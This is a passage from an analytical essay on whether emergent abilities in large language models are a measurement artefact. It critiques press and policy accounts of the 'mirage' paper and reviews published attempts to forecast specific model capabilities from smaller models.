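Whether Miranda is right depends on how bad the smallest models are. In the invented example, single-token accuracy goes from 37% to 61%, 78% and 88%, which is too gradual to call a jump. Extending the example down to models with losses of 8, 4 and 2 gives accuracies of 0.03%, 2% and 14%. Over the whole range, the curve starts flat and then climbs, but this follows from the formula and an assumed range of losses. In the GPT-3 experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues report the jump on answers of four or five digits.

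The article in Communications of the ACM attributes a broader recommendation to the researchers than they make in their NeurIPS paper. Koyejo told the magazine that benchmarks without partial credit can give misleading results that "undermine AI". The reporter paraphrases the researchers as arguing that scores should depend less on whether a model did exactly the right thing and more on how close it came. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write that continuous metrics are "probably better for accurate scaling forecasts". Their advice still leaves exact match as a reasonable metric, though they say that anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing metric may need a lot of test data.

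Schaeffer also gave the magazine a basketball example to show how a cutoff can make a small change look large. Suppose 100 players each take 100 three-point shots, and a player passes only by making at least 90. If one player passes and the other 99 fall just short, the pass rate is 1% even though the average player makes about 88% of the shots. The article then adds another 100 players, three of whom pass, and describes the success rate as having improved by 300%. The number of passes rose from one to four, but four out of 200 is 2%, so the rate only doubled.

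Elsewhere the magazine is cautious. It quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says a sharp increase "may simply be an artifact" of the measurement. It also reports that some data scientists expect sudden jumps to continue even with better metrics, and that the Stanford group agrees more research is needed.

### A careful account and the word "debunked"

CSET's explainer for policymakers is the most careful of these accounts about prediction. It presents the rescoring as real progress and adds that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in practice. It also notes that researchers applied the gradual metrics after the jumps had been observed, which leaves open whether anyone could forecast performance in advance.

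CSET's explainer has flaws as well. CSET unfairly describes the alternative metrics as having been "developed" only after researchers discovered the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics afterwards but did not invent them, since the Brier score dates from 1950 and BIG-Bench already used it. CSET is too generous in writing that the group could "directly predict" the sudden changes in exact match from the gradual metric. The group predicted how accuracy would fall with longer answers, for models they had already tested.

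CSET also reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives, citing the mirage paper's influence, considered Wei and colleagues' work "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But the footnote in the committee's letter cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft paper about GPT-4, so CSET may have misidentified the work the committee was criticizing. If the committee did mean Wei and colleagues, "debunked" is too strong. The mirage paper offers another explanation for some of their examples, and they had already raised the possibility that harsh metrics were hiding gradual progress.

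### Three readings of one paper

These accounts attribute up to three claims to the paper: that the jumps depend on the metric, that abilities are predictable, and that emergent abilities don't exist. The table sorts the accounts by which of these claims they include. It shows the range of readings, not how often researchers make each one.

| Account | Jumps depend on the metric | Abilities are predictable | Emergent abilities don't exist |
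|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the headline |
| Quanta Magazine, 2024 | Yes | Yes, with dissent | Yes, with dissent |
| AI Index, 2024 | Yes | Implied | No, only "often" a matter of measurement |
| Miranda, 2024 | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| CSET | Yes | In part, with advance forecasts left open | Yes, then qualified |
| Communications of the ACM | Yes | Left open | Left open |
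| Stanford reading group, 2026 | Yes | Not claimed | Yes |

The last row comes from slides that a Stanford reading group used in 2026. One slide gives Schaeffer and colleagues' answer to the question of whether emergent abilities are real as "no". The speaker may have qualified this aloud, but the slide omits both the word "some" and the disclaimer.

The same slides attribute emergent abilities to "discontinuous" metrics and contrast these with metrics that are smooth in the probability of a correct token. They leave out nonlinear metrics, which are the other half of the paper's explanation. If p is the probability of a correct token, expected exact match on a ten-token answer is roughly p^10, which is a smooth function of p but still produces the jump. Someone who took the slides literally might trust any smooth metric to show gradual progress.

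Other recent work is worded more carefully. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and Berti and colleagues (2025) both describe a dispute, and neither implies that emergent abilities have turned out not to exist.

The reading about predictability is the hardest to trace to a single mistake. The AI Index concludes that the findings challenge a belief that models "will inevitably learn new, unpredictable behaviors as they scale". Wei and colleagues claimed only that nobody could foresee such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, not that models would inevitably learn them. The link to predictability was already in the mirage paper, whose abstract uses the word "predictable". A reader would need to check the experiments to notice that none of them involves forecasting a larger model's score.

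## Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

The mirage paper doesn't forecast how a larger model will perform, but a reader who takes it to show that abilities are predictable still has a good argument. If a forecaster knows how the loss on each answer token falls with scale and how long the answers are, she can calculate the steep accuracy curve before anyone trains the larger model. The curve is steep because the chance of getting an n-token answer right is roughly p to the power n, where p is the chance of getting each token right.

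In the invented ten-token example, the forecaster has only the two smallest models, with losses of 1.0 and 0.5. On a test of 100 questions both may well score zero under exact match, so she can't extrapolate from accuracy. But the loss halved when the model grew tenfold. She expects it to halve twice more, to 0.25 at 100 billion parameters and 0.125 at 1,000 billion, and she converts those losses into exact-match scores of 8% and 29%. She has forecast an "emergent" ability from two models that seemed to lack it. This is the most natural reading of Koyejo's remark to Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

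The reasoning is sound, but it depends on having a scaling law for the loss and knowing the answer length, and the scaling law is harder to establish than it seems.

### Which loss?

Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts loss on general text, but a forecaster needs the loss on the answers to one particular task, which may fall much faster or slower. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 8%. Applying the general law and the accuracy formula to that score would have given a forecast of about 13% for the largest model, which scored 80%.

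A careful forecaster would have measured the loss on addition itself in the smaller models and extended that trend, rather than using the general law. But she would then be relying on a curve through a few points on one task instead of a known law, and she would have to hope that the trend continues.

Cross-entropy loss does not always change smoothly with scale. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics of the 2022 work, Wei plots the loss for two BIG-Bench tasks. On modified arithmetic, the loss is only slightly smoother than the usual score. On a task that asks for text in a phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. Two tasks are not many, but they are enough to show that a forecaster can't assume the loss is smooth without checking.

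### What a forecast needs

A smooth curve describes results that somebody already has. A forecast is about a result that nobody has yet, and it needs several things besides smoothness:

- a surrogate metric, meaning a smoother stand-in for the score people care about, which the forecaster chose before seeing the large model's result
- a fit that uses only the small models
- a known link from the surrogate to the target score
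- a stated error, so that others can later tell whether the forecast was right

Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the jumps were known, and they don't report fitting a curve to the small models alone. Their formula approximately relates loss to accuracy, but they give no estimate of its error. So readers can't treat the gradual curve as a successful forecast.

A forecast should also arrive early enough to be useful. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied this within training runs rather than across model sizes. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence, which happened after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order in which the networks would learn this almost exactly, but typically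 only 50 steps ahead, when the jump in ability was already under way. Howe calls this "a nowcast, not a forecast". A signal from inside the network predicted the order equally well, typically 975 steps ahead.

The networks also showed some partial success before the jump, but this had almost no correlation with when the jump came. These are toy networks learning an artificial language, so the result may not carry over to large models. Still, it is evidence against assuming that partial success must predict when full success will come.

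### Straightening a curve afterwards

Anyone can make a rising set of scores lie on a straight line by choosing the scale after seeing them, so it matters whether the scale was chosen first. For example, four models, each ten times the size of the one before, might score 1%, 2%, 3% and 90%. On a scale that labels those scores levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models improve by exactly one level at every step.

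The trend fits the four scores perfectly but is useless for forecasting. It implies that the next model will reach level 5, but level 5 could be 91% or 99%, because the scale is defined only for those four scores. A forecaster who had seen only the first three models would have had no reason to invent levels, since the percentages already formed a straight line. She would have forecast 4% for the fourth model.

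Edit distance and the Brier score are much better than this, since both have a definite value for any answer a model might give. But researchers can choose from dozens of respectable metrics, and if they choose after seeing the results, the metric they pick will tend to look more informative than it turns out to be on the next task.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give an idea of how much hindsight helps. For 18 language models, they calculated 80 candidate metrics from the probabilities each model gave to the tokens of worked solutions. They then used rank correlation to measure how well the metrics ordered the models on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A correlation of 1 means exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation.

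| How they chose the surrogate | Best single metric | Best combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the results on all six benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| On four benchmarks, then tested on the other two | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Some of the drop may have another cause, because the surrogates in the second row were also chosen using only 60% of the models. Even so, the surrogates kept most of their value on benchmarks not used to choose them, which is encouraging for forecasting. The loss on general web text scored only 0.36. But ranking existing models is easier than predicting the score of one that doesn't exist yet, and no single metric was best on every benchmark.

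### How a small error grows

Suppose the largest model's true loss could be 20% higher or lower than the forecaster's prediction of 0.125, so anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15. A small measurement error could cause a miss that large. She extrapolated from two models, and if she had measured the second model's loss as 0.53 instead of 0.50, the same method would have given her about 0.15. The 6% error in that measurement grows to nearly 20% over two further tenfold increases in size.

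The effect on exact match depends on how long the answers are.

| Answer length | Loss 0.15 | Loss 0.125 | Loss 0.10 | Highest score ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 88% | 90% | 1.05 |
| 10 tokens | 22% | 29% | 37% | 1.6 |
| 50 tokens | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 12 |

Exact match is e^(−nL), so the answer length n multiplies any error in the loss L. An error of 0.025 in the loss changes the exponent by 0.25 for a ten-token answer and by 1.25 for a fifty-token answer. If the loss could be off by that much in either direction, the forecast predicts exact match well for one-token answers and roughly for ten-token answers, but for fifty-token answers the top of the predicted range is about twelve times the bottom.

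The twelvefold range hardly matters for this model, since a model that scores 0.7% is about as useless as one that scores 0.06%. But the same uncertainty affects the estimate of how large a model must be to be useful. On the original trend, a model needs about 7 trillion parameters to get half of the ten-token answers right. If the second model's loss had been 0.53, the estimate would be 16 trillion, and if it had been 0.47, it would be 3.4 trillion. A forecaster can be quite sure that the ability is coming and still be wrong about the required model size by a factor of about two in either direction.

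All of this assumes that the accuracy formula is exact, but real errors aren't independent, so the link from loss to accuracy is uncertain too. That uncertainty can cause a larger forecast error than uncertainty in the loss. For the 10-billion-parameter model, it accounted for the difference between 0.7% and 61% accuracy.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can also give the right option more probability and still score worse. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the only wrong option 0.05, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.30. The larger model has a lower loss on the right option, but it picks the wrong one, so the grade falls from 1 to 0. The Brier score, calculated here from each option's share of the probability given to the two options, also worsens, from 0.11 to 0.36. To predict either metric, a forecaster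 has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later made this point, and three of the nine researchers who wrote it had also written the mirage paper. It found that switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though that score is continuous.

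Errors can also build up between the stages of a forecast. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared two-stage forecasts, which predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, with forecasts that predict accuracy directly from compute. The two-stage forecasts missed the larger models' accuracy by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points on average, about three times the error of the best direct method. The researchers attribute this to compounding errors. The loss used as a surrogate for accuracy was not obviously at fault, since every surrogate they tried tracked accuracy closely. Fitting the small models closely did not guarantee a better forecast either. Of two direct formulas, the one that fitted the small models better did slightly worse on the large ones.

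### Wei's condition and Li's question

Wei accepts that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric. He writes that a smooth surrogate would be "very significant" if it let researchers predict the score they care about. When he wrote the post, he had seen no substantial evidence that any surrogate could do this for exact match or multiple choice. He and his co-authors had reported falling cross-entropy loss in 2022, but they had not been able to use it to predict the jumps from smaller models.

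Wei argues that a steadily improving surrogate is not much of a forecast if it tells us only that the target score will rise eventually. He says nobody had studied well enough when the rise would come or how accurately it could be predicted. He contrasts GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which researchers could predict from models with a tiny fraction of its compute, with behaviours that nobody could predict even from models with half the compute.

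This is a better argument than Wei's more familiar one, that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. It holds even if all of the mirage paper's experimental results are correct. Two people could agree about every curve in the paper and still disagree about predictability, because only one of them expects the surrogate to predict the target score. Nobody had found a good surrogate when Wei made the argument, but that does not show that none exists, and he calls the question open.

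Tianshi Li objects that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump or when, and a working surrogate isn't enough to answer that. Schaeffer and colleagues do partly explain which metrics to suspect, namely those with all-or-nothing scoring, especially of long answers. But in their own experiments, all-or-nothing accuracy on single images rose gradually, so the scoring rule alone isn't enough to predict whether there will be a jump.

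The paper provides no way to predict when an ability will appear in models that nobody has trained. A forecaster would have to estimate the formula's constants, c and α, from measurements on the task in question, which is possible only if somebody has thought of the task and written a test for it.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) extends this point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jump height rises steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who tracks her jump height can tell when she is close to succeeding because he knows how high the hurdle is. But many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and nobody may know how to break the task into steps until something has solved it. The post concludes that even an exact forecast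 of a model's loss may not show which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

The argument for predictability assumes that the forecaster knows n, the answer length in the accuracy formula, but for the tasks people most want to forecast, she often won't. Addition is an unusually easy case because everyone agrees on what the digits are and how many there should be. A proof or a working computer program can take many forms and lengths, so there is no single correct string of tokens to count errors against.

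### What a smooth metric is good for

The best reply on behalf of Schaeffer and colleagues is that a forecaster needs a trend to extend, and accuracy has none if every small model scores zero. The objections above only arise once someone has found a measurement that does have a trend. Edit distance and the Brier score can provide one, and so can exact match if the test is long enough. In the invented example, ten thousand questions would give the 10-billion model about 67 correct answers, give or take 8. If the accuracy formula held, that would be enough to estimate the model's loss to within 2% or 3% without any surrogate.

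Krajewski and colleagues offer some support for this. Their most successful method skips the surrogate and fits −log(accuracy) as a power of training compute. The mirage paper's formula implies a curve of the same shape, since −log(exact match) is nL. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, and they report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. So the method helps once an ability has begun to show. Before then, when people most want a warning, a forecaster still needs partial credit or a very large test.

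The partial credit that works best may resemble what the Stanford group used. When Patel and colleagues had to choose a single metric, they most often chose the share of tokens where the model's top prediction matched the worked solution, with rare tokens weighted more heavily. Apart from the weighting, this is close to counting the correct digits in a sum.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not recommend any type of metric for forecasts in the May 2023 version of their paper. In the NeurIPS text, they added that continuous metrics are "probably better" for this purpose. They also tell anyone who wants to predict scaling behaviour to think about how a score is calculated from cross-entropy, "so that one isn't surprised". This is sensible advice, but they do not promise that continuous metrics will work for forecasting.

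Alex Tamkin of Anthropic took a similar view of the paper, telling Quanta Magazine that he hoped researchers would use it as a jumping-off point for "a science of prediction". In an online discussion of the abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues, a commenter asked what metrics like edit distance had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. A defender of the paper expected that progress had continued to look gradual under those metrics. If so, that would be a successful prediction about the surrogate metrics, but it would still leave open whether they can predict the scores people care about.

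## How well specific capabilities have been forecast

In 2024, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six other researchers asked why it was still so hard to predict a model's score on a particular benchmark. They published their answer at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The first three would have had little reason to ask if their mirage paper had already shown that capabilities are predictable.

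### Four steps from a probability to a mark

For the prediction paper, the nine researchers tested five families of open language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from school science to common sense. One family, Pythia, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For some other families, they used snapshots of a single model at different points in its training, so compute grew while size stayed the same.

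Researchers often mark such questions from the model's probabilities, without asking it to write anything. The mark comes at the end of a chain of four quantities:

1. the log likelihood of the right option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it out of everything it could write
2. that probability itself
3. the right option's share of the probability that the model gives to all the options on offer
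4. accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise

The Brier score also comes from the shares, so it is an alternative to accuracy at the last step.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely each quantity followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of a benchmark of school science questions, the rank correlation between compute and log likelihood was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log likelihoods to probabilities does not change the correlations, because the models stay in the same order. For shares, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

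Part of the final drop comes from using a correlation to judge an all-or-nothing score. If only the largest of a family's eight models gets a question right, the change is perfectly clean, but the rank correlation between score and compute is only 0.58 because the other seven scores are tied. This doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since log likelihoods and shares are both continuous.

### A better model that gets the question wrong

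The larger drop comes from the probability given to the wrong options. As in the earlier two-option example, a model can give the right option more probability and still get the question wrong. Suppose option A is right and option B is wrong. The smaller model gives A a probability of 0.10 and B 0.08, and the rest goes to text that isn't an option. The larger model gives A 0.20, but it answers correctly only if it gives B less than 0.20.

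| | Smaller model | Larger model, if B rises to 0.15 | Larger model, if B rises to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Log likelihood of A | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A's share of the two options | 56% | 57% | 44% |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Brier score over both options | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Each Brier score in the table is the sum of the squared errors on both options, as the nine researchers calculate it, so it is twice what the version described earlier would give.

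The log likelihood of A is the same in the last two columns, so a forecaster who predicted A's probability perfectly would not know which column to expect.

Wrong options often gain probability as models improve. For example, a model that has learned that a question calls for a planet's name may give more probability to every planet on the list. On several benchmarks in the prediction paper, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But among cases where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones still varied by many orders of magnitude.

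The researchers argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a few hundred questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong options changes whether the answer is marked correct only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. They don't measure how much averaging over questions helps. It may help quite a lot, since Krajewski and colleagues later found that a simple formula described accuracy on several popular benchmarks well.

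### What this changes about the 2023 result

In the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. In the prediction paper, they and their co-authors found that the Brier score followed compute about as poorly as the probability shares used to calculate it.

The two results are compatible, because the first is about the shape of a curve averaged over a whole task and the second is about how closely single questions follow compute. But the second undermines a common inference from the first, that scoring a capability with a continuous metric makes it predictable. The Brier score and the log likelihood of the right option are both continuous, but only the log likelihood followed compute closely. It ignores the wrong options, which helps it follow compute but also means that a forecaster can't predict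 the mark from it.

In the prediction paper, the researchers acknowledge that they used scores from whole model families and did not test whether small models could predict large ones. A score's correlation with compute is only a rough guide to whether such predictions would work, since a score that falls and then rises in a regular way would have a low correlation and might still be predictable. The researchers also studied only multiple-choice questions. Some of the best forecasts come from tasks where the model writes its own answer, so there is no fixed list of wrong options to compete with the right one.

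### GPT-4 and the code problems

OpenAI had forecast one capability of a frontier model before the mirage preprint came out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short program, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

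For the second forecast, OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The mirage paper's formula for exact match has the same form. The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They report that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that most of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

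This is a real forecast, and it supports the optimistic reading of the mirage paper better than anything in the paper itself. Small models that would fail most of these problems on a first attempt still provided enough information to predict how a far larger model would do.

The forecast also had favourable conditions. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The researchers explain that they could fit the law only where every model solved every problem at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. So they had to predict how fast a weak ability would improve, not whether a missing one would appear.

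The average logarithm also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score most people would quote. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 90% of the time, its average pass rate is about 45%. A model that solves both 9.5% of the time has the same average logarithm but an average pass rate of only 9.5%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty narrows this gap.

OpenAI gives no numerical error for the HumanEval forecasts and plots only one of the six groups. The company also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the forecasts. Its researchers acknowledge that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Their example is a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have led to a wrong prediction of failure.

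### Sampling until something works

A group based mainly at Tsinghua University tried to do the same thing publicly. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agreed with Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo about tests with too few questions but disagreed with changing the metric. They argued that a smoother metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in the score that people care about, so they kept the original score and measured it far more finely.

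Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds a fixed number of times, usually once or twice. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If a model first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.005%, whereas a single attempt would almost certainly score zero. The researchers stopped at around 100,000 attempts per problem and found success rates of about one in 100,000 in small models, which rose steadily with model size.

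They then trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would write code. They made the prediction before training the largest model and report a deviation of 0.05%. Such a small deviation is probably partly luck. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters and proportionally less training data. OpenAI's forecast covered a thousandfold gap in compute.

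Some tasks did not follow the formula. Their success rates rose smoothly but at an increasing speed, faster than a power law of this kind allows. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". A forecaster who fits the usual law to small models on such a task will predict too low a success rate for a large one, even though the curve is smooth and measured very precisely on the original metric.

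PassUntil also needs a way to check answers automatically and a task on which random guessing almost never works. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a four-option question, which hides the small improvements the method was meant to find. The researchers removed test items whose answers were common words, because a model could guess them.

### Eighteen tasks out of forty-six

These two successes involved carefully prepared models and selected problems. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often ordinary benchmarks are as predictable, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly as loss on general text fell, following a simple formula. On the other 28, performance got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, was too noisy to interpret, or had no trend.

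The 39% figure is lower than supporters of predictability would like, but it measures how well a formula fits, not whether forecasts succeed. A better formula might still predict some of the 28.

The result for a given task also depends on the study. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and found clear differences on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had given models different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On another benchmark, BoolQ, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. So the 39% might be higher with better experiments, and Lourie and colleagues say that downstream scaling laws are unreliable "under current practice", which better techniques may improve. But a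 developer can't assume that her own models will follow a clean trend from someone else's study.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change a forecast. The same researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. On one reasoning benchmark, the two kinds of model seemed to improve at the same rate when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one kind seemed much better when they measured it on code. On a second benchmark, changing the text reversed which kind looked better.

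*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of how well small trials predict large models, offers a partial explanation. It cites evidence that loss and capability correspond closely as long as the training data stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. This helps a developer who scales up a fixed recipe more than one who improves the data between generations. The review also concludes that choosing metrics carefully can reduce irregular scaling but does not eliminate it.

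### The Stanford group's own backtest

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the mirage paper, later ran the kind of test it lacked. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), they and Noam Levi used the Pythia models to forecast success on mathematics problems where the model writes out a solution. They set aside the Pythia model that took the most compute to train, fitted formulas to models that took less, and compared the prediction with the result. This was a backtest, since the model they set aside already existed.

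On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, forecasts from compute were reliable when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. In that range, the error levelled off at about 10%. When the fit used only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

That 10% is an error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so its effect on the forecast score depends on the true pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the forecast would fall between about 47% and 54%. If it is 1%, the forecast would fall between about 0.6% and 1.6%. The forecast is therefore least precise, in relative terms, when the ability is just beginning to show.

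Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate with a formula based on the probability that a model gives to a worked solution. The formula's constants were stable even when it was fitted only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, and they see this as promising for long-range forecasts. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall than those from compute, and using the formula before training a model would require a separate forecast of the probability that model will give to the worked solutions. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the constant they tracked was stable over a much shorter range, about a hundredfold, and they don't know why.

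This is much better evidence of predictability than the mirage paper offered, because both the extrapolation distance and the forecast error are reported. But it comes from one family of models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and from 128 problems on each benchmark.

### Fifty questions

In May 2026, Stanford HAI reported in *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* that Truong, Tu, Schaeffer and Koyejo had greatly cut the cost of predicting how "the largest of large language models" will scale. Their paper is *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026).

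Their method comes from the theory behind standardised school tests. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, z. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. On a question of difficulty 4, models with abilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6 have success rates of 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the success rate starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Truong and colleagues found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which makes ability convenient to extrapolate.

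Once researchers have estimated how hard each question is from earlier models' answers, they can test a new model on only a few well-chosen questions. Truong and colleagues used 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, which contain 37,682 questions in total. They fitted trends to the results of small models trained on different mixtures of data and predicted which mixture would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. The method matched the best existing approach on three benchmarks, beat it on four, and found no useful trend on the other three. They think this is because nearly all the questions on those three benchmarks are equally hard, so the answers provide little information about ability.

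Stanford HAI's account leaves out the three failures and overstates how far the forecasts reach. A model with 1 billion parameters is small by current standards, since even GPT-3, released in 2020, was 175 times larger. The main test was also about ranking data mixtures, and a forecaster can pick the best mixture with little idea what score a model trained on it will achieve.

More importantly for the mirage debate, the method needs questions whose difficulty is already known from other models' answers. Truong and colleagues say that this restricts it to established benchmarks, and they contrast it with scaling laws that extrapolate to untried amounts of compute. They showed that a model's ability on an easy set of science questions predicted its results on a harder set, which would help with spotting a new ability early, but other models had already answered the harder questions too. The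 method is an efficient way to place a new model on a known scale, but it was not designed to predict when a model will first do something that no model has done before.

### How far the forecasts reached

| Forecast | What the researchers extended | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Average log pass rate on code problems | 1,000 times the compute | Accurate on most groups of problems, too high on the easiest |
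| Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Success rate from repeated attempts at writing code | About 2.6 times the compute | 0.05% off |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025 | Log pass rate on word problems | About 100 times the compute | About 10% off on the log scale |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 2025 | Log accuracy on several benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | More accurate than two-stage forecasts |
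| Truong and colleagues, 2026 | Ability, from 50 questions per benchmark | Up to 1 billion parameters | Useful rankings on seven benchmarks, no trend on three |

The errors are on different scales, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that forecasts of specific capabilities sometimes work, so they are not impossible in principle. Berti and colleagues report that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

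Only the first forecast in the table concerned a frontier model. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2023 that they planned to register predictions for many capabilities before future training runs, and hoped others would too. A public record of such predictions, including the failures, would be much stronger evidence than a few published successes, since researchers have less reason to write up a failed forecast.

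None of these forecasts shows that anyone can predict an ability when smaller models show no trace of it, though in some cases the trace was as faint as one success in 100,000 attempts. Multiple-choice questions make prediction harder because guessing already gives a fair score. According to the prediction paper's review of earlier work, three studies from 2024 each concluded that nobody can reliably forecast performance on a task until some models do better than chance. Forecasts that have to wait until then may give little warning of a new ability.

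### Averages and single tests

Gadre and colleagues, from whose study Lourie, Hu and Cho took their 46 tasks, were more optimistic about forecasting average performance. They found clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at tasks one at a time. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that overall loss can follow a smooth curve while some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse. They doubt that any simple formula can cover all these cases, and they propose training a neural network to make the forecasts instead.

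An average score can be perfectly predictable even if performance on every task in it jumps. If ten tasks each go from 0% to 100% at a different model size, with one jump per doubling in size, the average rises by exactly ten points per doubling. A forecaster who extends that line will predict the average correctly until models can do all ten tasks, but she can't tell from it which task will jump next. If only one of the tasks is dangerous, she can't use the average to predict when models will be able to do it.

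In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4 improved unevenly on GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, the score rose from near the bottom 10% of human candidates to near the top 10%. On an advanced school exam in English language, both models got the same low grade. The score on the AMC 12, an American mathematics competition, doubled from 30 to 60 out of 150, while the score on the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils, fell from 36 to 30. A forecast that "exam performance will improve" would have been correct, but it would have left out most of what a user wanted to know, such as which scores would rise and by how much.

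These comparisons are relevant to forecasting but provide little evidence about emergence with scale alone. OpenAI disclosed neither the data nor the training methods behind GPT-4, so size may account for only part of the difference between the two models. The same applies to any comparison of systems from different developers or different years. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use thousands of results from such varied models to estimate the score that the best-performing models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and they examine how stable that limit is as training methods change. This estimate may be more useful than a curve for a single model family to a company deciding how much compute to buy, but it can't show whether an ability appeared because models got bigger or because developers got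 better at training them.

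## Whether gradual improvement means nothing new appears

All of these forecasts depend on larger models gaining new abilities. Some readers of the mirage paper conclude that no new abilities appear, because they think a larger model is only slightly better at what smaller models already did.

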